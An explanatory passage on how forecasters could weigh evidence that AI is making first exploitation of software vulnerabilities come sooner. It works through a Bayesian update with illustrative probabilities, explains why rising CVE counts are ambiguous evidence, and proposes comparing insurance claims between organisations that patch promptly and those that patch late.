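How much a forecaster should update on an observation depends on how much more likely it is if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI is making first attacks come sooner. They think VulnCheck's 31-day count has a 70% chance of passing 250 if that is true and a 20% chance if it is false, because better detection could also raise the count. If the count passes 250, their estimate should rise to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. Suppose they also think Mandiant's mean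 has a 60% chance of falling again if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If they see only that fall, their estimate should rise to about 55%. These probabilities are invented, but writing down real ones before the data arrive makes it harder to treat every new figure as confirmation.

Some popular figures could support either forecast. More CVE records can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that organisations are cataloguing old ones, or that attackers have more published flaws to choose from. If different people found the same flaw more often, keeping a reported flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix would be riskier, but defenders would also be more likely to find the flaws that attackers are hoarding.

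Losses would be the most informative measurement, particularly if insurers published separate claims figures for organisations that update automatically and those that patch late. If Murphy and Stone are right, claims from the late patchers should grow faster as attacks get cheaper. If claims rise equally in both groups, attackers are probably getting in by routes that patching doesn't close, such as stolen passwords.
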